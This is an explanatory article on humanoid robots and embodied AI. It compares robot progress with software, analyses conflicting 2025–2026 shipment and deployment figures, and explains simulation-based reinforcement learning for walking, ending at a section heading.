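# Humanoid robots and embodied AI: what they can do, and why their deployment lags behind software

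## What embodied AI is, and what the comparison with software measures

Embodied AI is machine learning that senses the physical world and acts on it through a body. The body can be a robot arm, a drone, a four-legged walker or a car. The most closely watched kind is the humanoid robot, which has a torso, a head, two arms and usually two legs, though many market counts include versions on wheels. Its makers argue that a human-shaped machine can work in places built for people, with stairs, door handles and shelves at chest height.

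Investors have put a great deal of money into robotics. Much of it rests on the idea, described by Posa (2025) in *Physical Learning for Robotics*, that machine learning on large amounts of data will produce physical skill just as it produced skill with language. Posa, a robotics researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, also writes that robotics still lags far behind AI that has no body, and that robots cannot yet match a toddler's dexterity. Most people in the field would agree. But the size of the lag depends on what one counts, and comparisons between robots and chatbots often count different things for each.

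### Moving a tote: the basic terms

Suppose a humanoid robot in a warehouse has to lift a plastic tote, an open-topped storage box, from a shelf and set it on a conveyor belt. Cameras show the shelf and the tote, and sensors in the joints report where the arms are. A computer works out the next movement, motors carry it out, and the cameras then show a slightly different scene. This loop of sensing, deciding and moving repeats many times a second until the tote is on the belt. A chatbot also turns input into output, but it can take longer to respond than the robot can, because a slipping tote keeps slipping while the robot's computer works.

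The policy is the function in the loop that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field, write it as π(A | o). The observation, o, consists of the camera images, the instruction ("move the tote to the conveyor") and the state of the robot's joints. A is an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that the policy predicts in one step. Chunks are used partly because large models produce an output only a few times a second, while a robot needs tens of commands a second to move smoothly. If the arm takes 50 commands a second and the model needs a fifth of a second to compute, each chunk must hold at least ten movements or the arm will stall. Chunks also reduce compounding error, in which one small mistake puts the arm in an unfamiliar position and makes the next mistake more likely.

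An actuator is the motor, gearing and electronics that drive a joint. Each independent way a joint can move is a degree of freedom, so an elbow that only bends has one. A hand needs six to hold the tote in any position and orientation, three for each.

Engineers have two main ways of giving the robot a policy. The first is imitation, in which a policy can learn from many demonstrations, each a recording of the robot moving the tote from shelf to belt. People record these demonstrations through teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot in real time, perhaps with a headset and hand controllers. They also use teleoperation to get work done. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, such as 1 if the tote ends up on the belt and 0 if it does not.

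Trial and error breaks totes and sometimes robots, so engineers usually run most of it in a simulator. The simulated tote has stiff walls and known friction, while the real one flexes and its contents slide about. The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy is moved from the simulator to the real machine. To reduce it, engineers often use domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics and images during training, including tote weight, friction and aisle lighting, in the hope that the real warehouse falls within the range.

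Two kinds of model are common in this field. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is first pretrained on images and text, then trained to output robot movements. Because of the pretraining, it already connects the word "tote" with what a tote looks like before it moves an arm. A world model predicts what the robot will observe next if it takes a given action, such as how the shelf will look if the left hand pulls first.

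An intervention is any time a person must help, correct or restart the robot, whether a worker frees a jammed tote or a remote operator takes over the arms. A shipment is a robot delivered to a buyer for any purpose, including research and display. A deployment is the use of a robot for work that a customer needs done. A delivered robot that carries the same tote back and forth all day so that its maker can record demonstrations counts as a shipment but not a deployment.

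### Moravec's paradox

Long before chatbots, roboticists had noticed that reasoning was easier to automate than movement. Hans Moravec, who worked on robot vision and movement at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known statement of this in *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988). He wrote that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests", but hard, perhaps impossible, to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of the book for The New Yorker, Leithauser (1989) wrote that a robot learns to play expert chess more easily than it learns to move the pieces.

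Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had to see, grasp and move for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the parts of the brain that do it. Abstract reasoning, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, so selection has had little time to improve it. People therefore misjudge both. Nobody notices how good people are at walking and picking things up, because nearly everyone can do these things, while a machine that does arithmetic well looks clever because people are poor at it.

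Moravec later put numbers on the argument in *The Universal Robot* (1991). He compared the circuitry of the retina with computer vision programs that do similar work, and estimated that matching one retina would take a billion computations a second. Scaling this up, he estimated that matching a whole brain would take about ten trillion. By this reckoning, the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about level in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement. He expected faster hardware to close much of the gap. He tentatively predicted that a first generation of general-purpose robots, running on a billion operations a second, would arrive between roughly 2000 and 2010, and that they would manage rough ground and stairs and handle most objects. Ordinary computers passed that speed long ago, but the robots did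 not arrive on schedule, so computing power cannot have been the only obstacle.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology, points out that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and check whether the tasks that are harder for people are easier for machines. Narayanan thinks this pattern seems obvious only because researchers overlook tasks that are easy for both, such as telling how bright an image is, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Neither kind makes an interesting research problem, and leaving them out makes the remaining tasks look like a paradox. He also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because reasoning may depend on the older machinery of perception and common sense and may not be a separate skill.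 He worries that the paradox encourages complacency. People used to cite computer vision as another problem that was hard for machines, until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012, using ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s. On this view, the paradox doesn't rule out a similar jump in robotics.

A more modest version of Moravec's paradox survives these objections. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, claims only that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at marking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Even this weaker claim makes human intuition a bad guide to robot videos. Fortune (2025) reported that speakers at its technology conference warned that robots that do backflips still struggle with stairs or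 with picking up a glass of water. A backflip is hard for a person, but a robot can perform it as a rehearsed movement on a known floor, with nothing to hold. To pick up a glass, the robot has to handle one that may be anywhere on the table, full or empty, wet or dry.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company that develops VLAs, attributes the paradox to a shortage of data, an explanation that needs no evolutionary history. Nobody writes online instructions for how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone knows how and nobody can put it into words, so a model trained on the web doesn't learn it. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), published by the company, offers some evidence. The company trained two models on the same set of household tasks. One had already learned from large amounts of robot data and succeeded about half the time. The other, a standard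 vision-language model without that background, never completed a task and got 9% of the way through on average. The company promotes robot data as the answer, so it has an interest in this result, but the comparison is fair. It shows that tasks of this kind currently require robot data. Finding out whether more of it would be enough requires a test against the rival explanations.

### From hand-built control to language models

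For most of the field's history, engineers programmed a robot's behaviour by hand. They described the body with equations of motion, calculated where each foot should land and how hard each joint should push, and wrote separate routines for each task. Moravec recalled that when researchers first connected cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, they were shocked that the best control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table.

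The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency, showed what hand-engineering could do four decades later. At its finals in 2015, robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall and climb stairs, while human operators guided them over a deliberately poor radio link. The winning team, from the South Korean institute KAIST, finished the course in just under 45 minutes. Several other robots fell over, some while opening the door.

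Learned walking controllers began to replace hand-written ones around 2019. That year, Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich used reinforcement learning to train a neural network in a simulator, then ran it on ANYmal, a real four-legged robot. Learned walking later spread to two-legged robots. With this approach, engineers specify the robot's body, the simulator and the reward instead of each step.

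A robot that can walk to a shelf still needs a way to decide what to do there. In 2022, researchers began using large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, as planners. But a language model by itself does not have information about what a particular robot can do. If someone asks for help with a spilled drink, it may suggest using a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one in the room. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* with SayCan, a system they built at Google around a wheeled robot with an arm.

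SayCan starts from a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". For each skill, a language model estimates how likely the description is as the next step, given the instruction, and a value function estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from where the robot is now. SayCan multiplies these two probabilities. Reinforcement learning produces the value function, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward is the probability of success.

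Suppose the instruction is to move the tote, and the robot is still across the room. With invented numbers, the language model might score "pick up the tote" at 0.6 and "go to the shelf" at 0.3. From this distance, picking up the tote might have a 0.05 chance of success, and driving to the shelf a 0.9 chance. Multiplying each score by its chance of success gives 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot drives to the shelf. SayCan then adds that step to the language model's prompt and scores the whole list again, repeating until the highest-scoring entry is "done".

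Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a real kitchen. It performed nearly twice as well as versions that ignored whether an action was feasible. Performance also improved when they used a better language model with the same arm. Robots can therefore benefit from progress in language models with little extra work, but the benefit is in planning. SayCan could only choose from skills it had already been taught, so a better language model would not help a robot that was bad at gripping totes. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) remove the fixed list of skills by having the model output the movements itself. Kadam and Parsa trace the term to RT-2, a later Google model that wrote robot actions as text tokens.

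### Three yardsticks

Claims that robots are catching up with software, or falling further behind, tend to mix three measures: what a robot has done once in a demonstration, what it does reliably without supervision, and what customers pay for. A robot can do well on one and badly on the others.

The household tasks that Physical Intelligence used for its comparison show how much the first two can differ. Benjie Holson, a roboticist, had proposed them as a "Humanoid Olympics": spread peanut butter, use a key, turn a sock inside out, wash a greasy pan. He meant them to be too hard for robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch. Robots had done almost all of them within about three months, which is very fast progress by the standard of the single demonstration. Holson called this "wild" when speaking to Scientific American, and said he had badly underestimated what such robots could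 do. Physical Intelligence needed under nine hours of new data for most of the tasks.

The average success rate was 52%. The company says that the policies were often inconsistent and that it had not tried to make them as reliable as it could, so 52% is not an upper limit. In the warehouse, a robot that attempted one tote a minute with that success rate would need an intervention about 29 times an hour, so often that the person standing by could move the totes instead. At 99%, it would need about five in an eight-hour shift. Yet videos of successful attempts could look identical for both robots. In 1991, Moravec complained of methods that produce a few showcase demonstrations and then bog down on real problems.

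Whether customers will pay for a robot is a separate measure. It depends on the robot's price, the wage it replaces and the cost of a failure, so a reliable robot can still be too expensive to sell. Moravec noted that the robots of his day cost as much as houses and were economical in only a few jobs, such as spot welding and spray painting. Conversely, laboratories and showrooms buy robots that could not do a day's work.

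Software is ahead of embodied AI on all three measures, but its lead is smallest for demonstrations. Language models can solve problems at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and robots can make a sandwich. Both fields are quickly adding new firsts.

The gap between software and robots is much larger for unattended work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Physical Intelligence's robots also succeeded about half the time, but on chores that take a person a few minutes. The comparison is rough because METR's tasks come mostly from software work, which a computer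 can often score automatically, and METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks. A 50% success rate is also far from reliable for either software or robots, though rerunning a failed program is usually easier than clearing up a dropped tote.

The gap between humanoid robots and software is widest in how many people use them. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, while the world's humanoid robots are fewer by several orders of magnitude on any estimate. Weekly users are only a rough proxy for paying customers, since many of them pay nothing. They also needed only a phone or computer they already owned, whereas every new robot customer needs a new machine. Even a capable machine can take a long time to reach customers. AI as Normal Technology notes that Waymo, the self-driving car company, started testing on public roads more than 15 years ago,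 and that the public is only now becoming aware of its cars.

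## What humanoid robots are doing now, and how to read the figures

There is no reliable public count of humanoid robots at work. Research firms count shipments, makers announce orders, customers announce trials, and news reports often treat all of these as robots at work. Estimating the number of working robots from shipments requires subtracting those sent to laboratories and stage shows, those used mainly to record training data, those still on trial, and those that have broken down or been put in storage. Published figures allow rough estimates of the earlier groups in this list but provide almost no basis for estimating the later ones.

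### Counting shipments

The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in 2025, while its competitor IDC estimated about 18,000. Part of the gap may come from different definitions. *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026) reports that IDC includes "semi-human" designs and wheeled humanoids, so a firm that counted only two-legged machines would arrive at a lower total. The figures for individual makers are also uncertain. IDC ranked the Shanghai company AGIBOT first, with about 5,200 robots, and its Chinese rival Unitree second. On the same day, Unitree announced that it had shipped more than 5,500 (CGTN, 2026), which would have put it first.

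Estimates for the first half of 2026 are further apart. Smart Analytics Global (SAG) counted about 19,100 robots, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026), a Turkish news report, gives IDC's figures for individual makers.

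| Research firm | All makers, first half of 2026 | AGIBOT | Unitree | Galbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | – |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | over 1,100 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | 400 |

Counting wheeled robots explains little of the difference between the three estimates. Counterpoint also counts them, and its estimate for Galbot, which sells wheeled robots, is more than twice IDC's. Unitree's best-selling humanoid, the G1, walks on two legs, yet the estimates for Unitree range from 5,000 to over 7,000. IDC's total is the highest mainly because it includes more robots from small makers. Counterpoint's top five companies account for 86% of its total. Excluding those five, Counterpoint counts about 3,000 robots and IDC about 9,600.

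Some of those extra robots are probably small, cheap consumer models, which makers have begun to sell online in China. The growth rates fit this explanation. IDC reported growth of 432% over a year and SAG 272%, so IDC must have counted about 4,700 robots in the first half of 2025 and SAG about 5,100. A year later IDC's count was much higher than SAG's, and a fixed rule about counting wheeled robots would not easily produce that change.

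A fourth firm, Frost & Sullivan, counted 36,000 sales in the same half-year, according to 世界新聞網's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026). The firm put total revenue at $540 million, below IDC's $740 million. Its average revenue per robot was therefore about $15,000, compared with IDC's $29,600, so Frost & Sullivan may be counting many small robots that the other firms leave out.

China's share is also easy to misread. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives the share of robots that customers in China bought, not the share that China made. Yeniçağ reported from the same IDC data that Chinese companies made more than 95% of the world total.

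### Where the robots go

IDC and SAG seem to disagree about what buyers wanted the robots for. IDC's figures show around 30% of first-half shipments going into what Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, called "real-world work". SAG classed more than 70% as "industrial and commercial", up from about 50% a year earlier.

IDC's categories are the clearer of the two. According to IT之家's *IDC：今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近 2.5 万台同比增长 432.1%，中国独占 1.9 万台* (2026), research and education, performance and display, and government data-collection centres together accounted for 69% of the robots, down from 83.8% in 2025. The other 31% went to factories, shops, transport and logistics companies, tourist sites and households. Calling all of this "real-world work" overstates it, because it includes small robots that parents buy to teach or entertain children, and IDC describes much of the factory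 and service use as companies still testing what the robots are good for.

SAG hasn't published a definition of its category, but its figures for individual makers suggest what it includes. Unitree made 31% of the robots in SAG's count, and SAG notes that research, education and performance make up a meaningful part of Unitree's business. To reach 70%, SAG must therefore class nearly every robot from other makers as industrial or commercial, or include a good many of Unitree's. AGIBOT's X2, a small model, is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots as entertainers. SAG very likely counts a rented dancing robot as commercial because customers pay for it, while IDC puts the same robot under performance.

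Counterpoint's breakdown supports IDC's reading. It attributes over 60% of shipments to entertainment, performance, data production and research combined, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehousing and logistics. Even if every robot in the last three groups were working, that would be only about 37% of shipments. The evidence that fits this reading least well is an estimate by HSBC analyst Helen Fang that about half of Chinese demand comes from factories, 30% from government and private programmes, and 20% from exhibitions. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports her estimate but does not specify how she classifies robots placed in factories to collect data.

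Unitree's sales show that a humanoid maker can do well without factory customers. I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* reports, citing Unitree's share prospectus, that humanoids brought in over 51% of the company's revenue in 2025, overtaking its four-legged robots for the first time. Counterpoint Research says Unitree's G1 humanoid is strongest in research and education.

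The percentages give an upper limit on the number of robots at work. IDC's mixed group comes to about 2,900 robots in 2025 and 7,700 in the first half of 2026, so at most about 10,600 humanoids in eighteen months went somewhere other than a laboratory, a school, a stage or a government data centre. Counterpoint's shares for manufacturing and warehousing come to about 4,000 robots in the half-year, some of them still on trial. According to Nexithon Technologies, Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, told Bloomberg in October 2026 that buyers had installed about 20,000 humanoids in the previous year but that only a few thousand were working. That is one executive's estimate, but it is consistent with the IDC and Counterpoint figures. A few thousand working humanoids is a reasonable guess for late 2026, though the true figure could easily be half or double that.

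Ordinary industrial robots, most of them arms bolted to the floor, are far more common than humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new installations in 2024, or more than 10,000 a week. At that pace, factories install as many in two and a half weeks as humanoid makers shipped in the first half of 2026, by IDC's count. They install 4,000, Counterpoint's figure for factory and warehouse humanoids, in less than three days.

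### Digit at GXO and Schaeffler

Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, has the longest commercial record with a humanoid. Its two-legged robot, Digit, moves plastic totes from wheeled mobile robots to a conveyor at the logistics company GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. GXO began with a trial in late 2023 and signed a multi-year contract in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Agility Robotics (2026) reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes so far.

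Neither company has published how many hours Digit worked to reach that total, so its hourly rate can only be estimated. Demaitre (2026), in *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger*, dates the milestone to 2025. If Digit reached it at the end of that year, the site averaged about 250 totes per working day over eighteen months, or 31 an hour in an eight-hour shift. Agility's investor slides list three robots at the site. If there were three throughout, each moved about ten totes an hour. The rate would be higher if Digit reached the milestone earlier or worked only part of each shift.

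In October 2026, at least nine months after Digit passed 100,000 totes, Agility and GXO were still giving the total as "more than 100,000". At the earlier pace, Digit would have moved about 50,000 more by then, so either the companies have not updated the figure or the robots have been moving fewer totes.

Schaeffler, a German maker of car and machine parts and an investor in Agility, also uses Digit in its American factories. According to Sellers, Agility told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Digit had moved about 25,000 totes at Schaeffler's facilities with roughly 98% operational accuracy. Nexithon Technologies attributes the 98% to GXO instead and adds that it applies only while the robot is on task. If the figure is a share of totes, Digit made some kind of error with about 500 of the 25,000.

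Schaeffler and Agility also disagree on how many robots Schaeffler has. Schaeffler said three in both December 2025 and July 2026, while Agility's slides list eight. *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, from New Market Pitch, a company that sells market research, describes eight-hour daily shifts at Schaeffler's plant in Cheraw, South Carolina, over roughly fifteen months. If the 25,000 totes came from that plant in that period, the plant handled about ten an hour, but Agility has not said which months its total covers.

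Agility also reports more than 65,000 operating hours for Digit across nine customer facilities, equal to about 32 people working full time for a year. If all those hours had gone into the 125,000 totes at GXO and Schaeffler, Digit would have moved fewer than two an hour, too slow for any customer to accept. Most of the hours must have gone into other sites and tasks, trials, or waiting while switched on. Digit 4, the current model, has to charge for an hour for every two hours it runs, according to Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, so keeping one workstation staffed around the clock would take at least one and a half robots.

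Reports describe the nine facilities differently. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, describes them as sites where Agility has deployed Digit. Demaitre refers to "commitments" at nine facilities, which could include places where no robot has started work. For example, according to press reports in April 2026, Toyota had contracted for seven robots for its Canadian plants while Agility was still installing three.

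These totals don't show how much help the robots needed. A tote that a worker had to straighten first counts the same as one that Digit moved alone. Nexithon Technologies notes that nobody has published the share of Digit's tasks that need a person, its totes per robot-hour or its uptime. Digit also works behind barriers that keep people away, which makes its job easier than the one its designers eventually want it to do.

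### Trials, orders and who is buying

Customer lists can overstate how much a robot is used. Sellers includes Amazon among Digit's customers. When GeekWire asked whether Amazon was an active customer, an Agility spokesperson said that Amazon had completed several pilots and that Agility looked forward to working with it again once the next model was ready. Amazon is also an Agility investor.

According to da Costa's *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street*, about 64% of Agility's 2025 revenue came from related parties, meaning people or companies with a financial tie to Agility. More than half reportedly came from five robots that one investor bought. Agility's largest order, for 1,000 of its coming Digit 5 robots, is also from a single related party and depends on Agility reaching agreed milestones. An investor may want the robots for its own factories, as Schaeffler does, but its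 purchases are weaker evidence of demand than those of a customer with no such tie.

Repeat business from GXO is better evidence. GXO has agreed to put Digit into two more warehouses, in North Carolina and Tennessee, from early 2027. It has also signed a letter of intent with Apptronik, a Texas company, for up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years, and has an agreement with Reflex Robotics. Working with several makers lets GXO compare them before it depends on any one. But a letter of intent is not a purchase, and the first of these Apollo robots would arrive only in late 2027.

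Agility's record shows why a count of working robots should exclude orders and plans. In July 2024 its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, described plans to roll out hundreds of Digits and then thousands the following year (Fortune, 2024). IDC put Agility's 2025 shipments in the tens. New Market Pitch's best estimate of the number of Digits worldwide in mid-2026 is about 75, with a range of 40 to 150.

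### Car plants, Chinese factories and training centres

The best-known result from a car plant comes from BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure 02 robots from the California company Figure AI loaded sheet-metal parts for eleven months. Sellers reported that they handled more than 90,000 parts, or about 380 per working day, and worked on the production of more than 30,000 cars. Figure AI says the robots ran for about 1,250 hours, which works out to 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds.

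That is much faster than Digit's pace, judging by the tote figures, but the jobs are different. A metal panel in a car plant arrives in the same rack and goes into the same holder every time. Factories already give this sort of task to ordinary robot arms, and BMW describes humanoids as a supplement to its existing automation. Figure has since retired the Figure 02 robots, so they don't count toward the number working now. BMW is testing a different humanoid, Hexagon Robotics' AEON, in Leipzig.

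China has far more humanoids in factories, but less detail is available about what they do there. Counterpoint Research reports groups of AGIBOT's G2 robots on production lines at the consumer electronics maker Longcheer and the car component maker Joyson Electronics. UBTECH sells mainly to car and electronics manufacturers and has raised its 2026 target for its Walker S factory robots to 5,000, up from 2,000 to 3,000. In March, Galbot announced successful tests on production lines at the battery maker CATL.

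In a Chinese trial, a robot made by PIABOT completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to Nexithon Technologies, and cut the time to process a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. That is about 285 tasks an hour, four times the rate of the BMW robots. But the count covers only one shift, and an error that happens once a week would be unlikely to show up in eight hours.

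Many other Chinese robots are used only to produce training data. In data-collection centres, people record demonstrations by teleoperating robots through tasks such as folding clothes or sorting parts. Leju Robotics has supplied its Kuavo robots to several such centres, and IDC lists government centres as a major destination for shipments. According to Counterpoint, unstaffed pharmacies and other shops have also become important places to gather training data. A robot that fetches medicines for customers while recording its movements is both a deployment and a source of data.

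Government targets could also make shipment figures harder to interpret. China's industry ministry and the regulator of its state-owned companies want the country to be able to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026. State-owned companies may buy robots partly to meet this target, and shipment figures don't distinguish those purchases from ones they would have made anyway.

Tesla has not yet sold its humanoid, Optimus, to other companies. Sellers reported that Tesla began building Optimus on a production line in Fremont, California, in the last quarter of 2026. On 21 October Elon Musk told investors that production would start slowly and that sales to other companies would begin around the end of 2027, first for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work. Robots that Tesla uses in its own plants could count as deployments if the plants need the work done, but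 Tesla would then be judging its own product.

### Homes and remote operators

Most humanoids that reach homes in 2026 are meant for uses other than chores. The consumer models that IDC describes are small and cheap, and their makers sell them as companions or teaching aids for children. A robot that talks and dances can be a good product for these uses even if it does no housework. UBTECH has started a separate brand, UWORLD, for the same market.

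1X, a company with roots in Norway, began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid meant to do housework. If NEO can't do a chore by itself, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee controls it remotely, watching through its cameras. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO that month, an operator controlled it for every chore she watched. Yeniçağ, reporting IDC's figures for the first half of 2026, lists 1X among the Western companies that were still focused on development and not yet shipping in large numbers.

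Remote operation lets a company sell a home robot before its control policy is good enough, and each session can become a demonstration for training. It also lets a stranger see into the house. If an operator spends ten minutes loading a dishwasher through the robot, the household saves some effort, but the chore still takes ten minutes of somebody's working time. To judge how much housework NEO does on its own, one would need to know the share of its working hours that an operator controls it.

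## Teaching a robot to walk in simulation

Even when a remote operator controls a humanoid's arms, software on the robot usually keeps it upright. Most of that software now comes from reinforcement learning in a simulator. Because most of the training happens on a computer, walking has progressed more like ordinary software than any other part of robotics has.

### From a body model to a walking policy

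Engineers start with a physics model of the robot. It lists the mass and shape of every rigid part, the range of every joint and the maximum torque, or turning force, that each motor can produce. The simulator uses this model to calculate the forces where the feet meet the ground and how the body moves over a few thousandths of a second, then repeats the calculation from the new position.

Engineers run thousands of copies of this simulation at once, because a graphics processor can do the same calculation for many robots simultaneously. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) describes a training run with 5,680 simulated environments on a single NVIDIA RTX 4090, a graphics card sold to gamers. If each copy ran in real time, one hour of training would give the policy nearly eight months of practice.

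Tens of times a second, the policy receives a simulated robot's joint angles, its tilt and the speed at which it should walk. It outputs a target angle for each joint, of which Unitree's G1 has 29. A simple controller turns each target into a torque:

torque = kp × (target angle − actual angle) − kd × joint speed

The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second damps the movement. Engineers choose the stiffness, kp, and the damping, kd.

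A typical walking reward adds points for moving at the requested speed and staying upright, and subtracts points for effort and jerky movement. Balancing these rewards and penalties takes work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that walking at the requested speed earns 1 point per time step but loses 0.7 for effort, leaving 0.3, while standing still earns 0.4 in partial credit for speed and has no penalty. The policy will learn to stand still. If the effort penalty is too small, the policy may learn a stamping gait that would wear out a real gearbox.

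At first the policy's outputs are close to random and the robots collapse. The usual learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), tries small random variations on the policy's actions. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each position. PPO makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than the critic expected, and limits how far the policy can change in one update. Training raises this score:

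J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], where ξ ~ p(ξ) and τ ~ p(τ | π, ξ)

- J(π) is the score of the policy π.
- r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive time steps.
- γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At 50 steps a second and γ = 0.99, a reward one second away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away about 8%. The policy therefore learns to avoid a fall that is about to happen, but not to plan a route.
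- ξ is a set of physical parameters, such as floor friction, torso mass and motor strength, and p(ξ) is the distribution from which the simulator draws them.
- τ is one complete attempt, with every position and action in it. It depends on the policy, the parameters and chance.
- E is the average over all these draws and attempts.

Because the score is an average over ξ, a policy that walks well on one floor but falls on most others scores low. When the score stops rising, engineers copy the network to the robot's own computer. If it works there without further training, they call the transfer zero-shot.

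### Repairing the sim-to-real gap

Domain randomisation means drawing ξ at random. Engineers use it for quantities that the simulator represents but whose real values they don't know, such as the friction of a customer's floor. One policy must then suit every floor in the range, so the robot may take short, cautious steps where longer ones would be safe. The alternative is system identification, in which engineers measure the real robot and set the simulator to match. According to *World Translation* (2026), randomisation gives up some performance, while identification can't capture effects that the simulator's equations leave out.

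Motors cause many of those effects. In a basic simulator, a motor delivers the commanded torque at once, but a real motor responds late, loses some torque to friction in its gears and weakens near its limit. To model this behaviour, Hwangbo and colleagues (2019) moved the legs of a real four-legged robot, ANYmal, for a few minutes and recorded how far each joint was from its target, how fast it was turning and what torque resulted. They trained a small neural network to predict the torque from the recent errors and speeds. They then used this network to simulate the motors, so that the walking policy was trained with realistic motor behaviour before it ran on the robot.

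The simulator contains exact values for the floor's friction and the torso's speed, but a real robot has no sensor for friction and can only estimate its speed. Engineers therefore often train a teacher policy that receives this privileged information, then train a student policy to produce the same actions from ordinary sensor readings. The student usually gets a short history of readings, which can reveal some of the missing information. For example, a foot that moves further than its joint angles should allow is probably slipping.

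There are several ways to use privileged information. *OmniXtreme* (2026), which covers fast and acrobatic movement, also gives it to the critic, since only the policy has to run on the robot. It adds random noise to the policy's observations to prepare the policy for imperfect sensors. *Efficiently Learning Robust Torque-based Locomotion Through Reinforcement with Model-Based Supervision* (Yan, Egle and colleagues, 2026) keeps a conventional walking controller and trains a policy to correct it. The teacher is a version of that controller with access to the simulator's true physics.

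Some errors appear only after a policy has run on the real robot. ASAP, a method that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA published in 2025, uses recordings from the robot to correct the simulator. Engineers train a policy in the ordinary simulator, run it on the robot and record what happens. When they replay the recorded actions in simulation, the simulated robot gradually departs from the recorded path. They train a second network to add a correction to each action that keeps the simulated robot on that path. They then train the policy further with these corrections, but remove them before running it on the real robot, because its motors already have the errors that the corrections imitate.

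*Contact-UAN* (2026) expresses a similar aim as an equation. Let f(s, a) be where the real robot ends up after taking action a in state s, and let g(s, a) be where the simulated robot ends up. Training looks for a correction μ, computed from observations o, that minimises the average of

‖ f(s, a) − g(s, a + μ(o)) ‖²

The double bars denote the distance between the two outcomes. The method compares joint positions and speeds, which robots normally record. Joints with the same type of motor share one network, so each recording provides more training examples.

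A correction can change the simulator's parameters, the target angles or the torques. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) compares these options. A torque correction can represent more kinds of error, because the simulator applies it at every physics step and not just when the policy acts. But a flexible motor correction can also compensate for errors that don't come from the motors, such as badly modelled terrain. *QuadVerse* (2026) applies the approach to a four-legged robot with about ten minutes of real walking data. Its procedure calibrates the simulated ground first to avoid this problem.

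The recorded data limits all these corrections, because ten minutes of walking contains little information about jumping. *HumanoidNDM* (2026) warns that adapted simulators are at high risk of failing outside the recorded conditions, and that training in them is too slow for a robot to keep updating its policy while it works. Its method instead learns a model of the robot's movement from real data and trains the policy through that model. Trial and error directly on the robot would avoid the simulator, but it is unstable with so little data and such a complicated body.

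Some policies work without such repairs. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) reports that a policy trained in simulation ran on a G1 with no real-robot fine-tuning and no dedicated sim-to-real pipeline. The robot walked, crouched and danced, and kept its balance when people pushed and dragged it. It could also squat on a soft mattress, a surface it had not been trained on, though walking steadily on one would need more training. The tests were informal and the paper gives no failure rate, but they suggest that the sim-to-real gap is already small for ordinary movement on a hard floor.

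### Copying human movement

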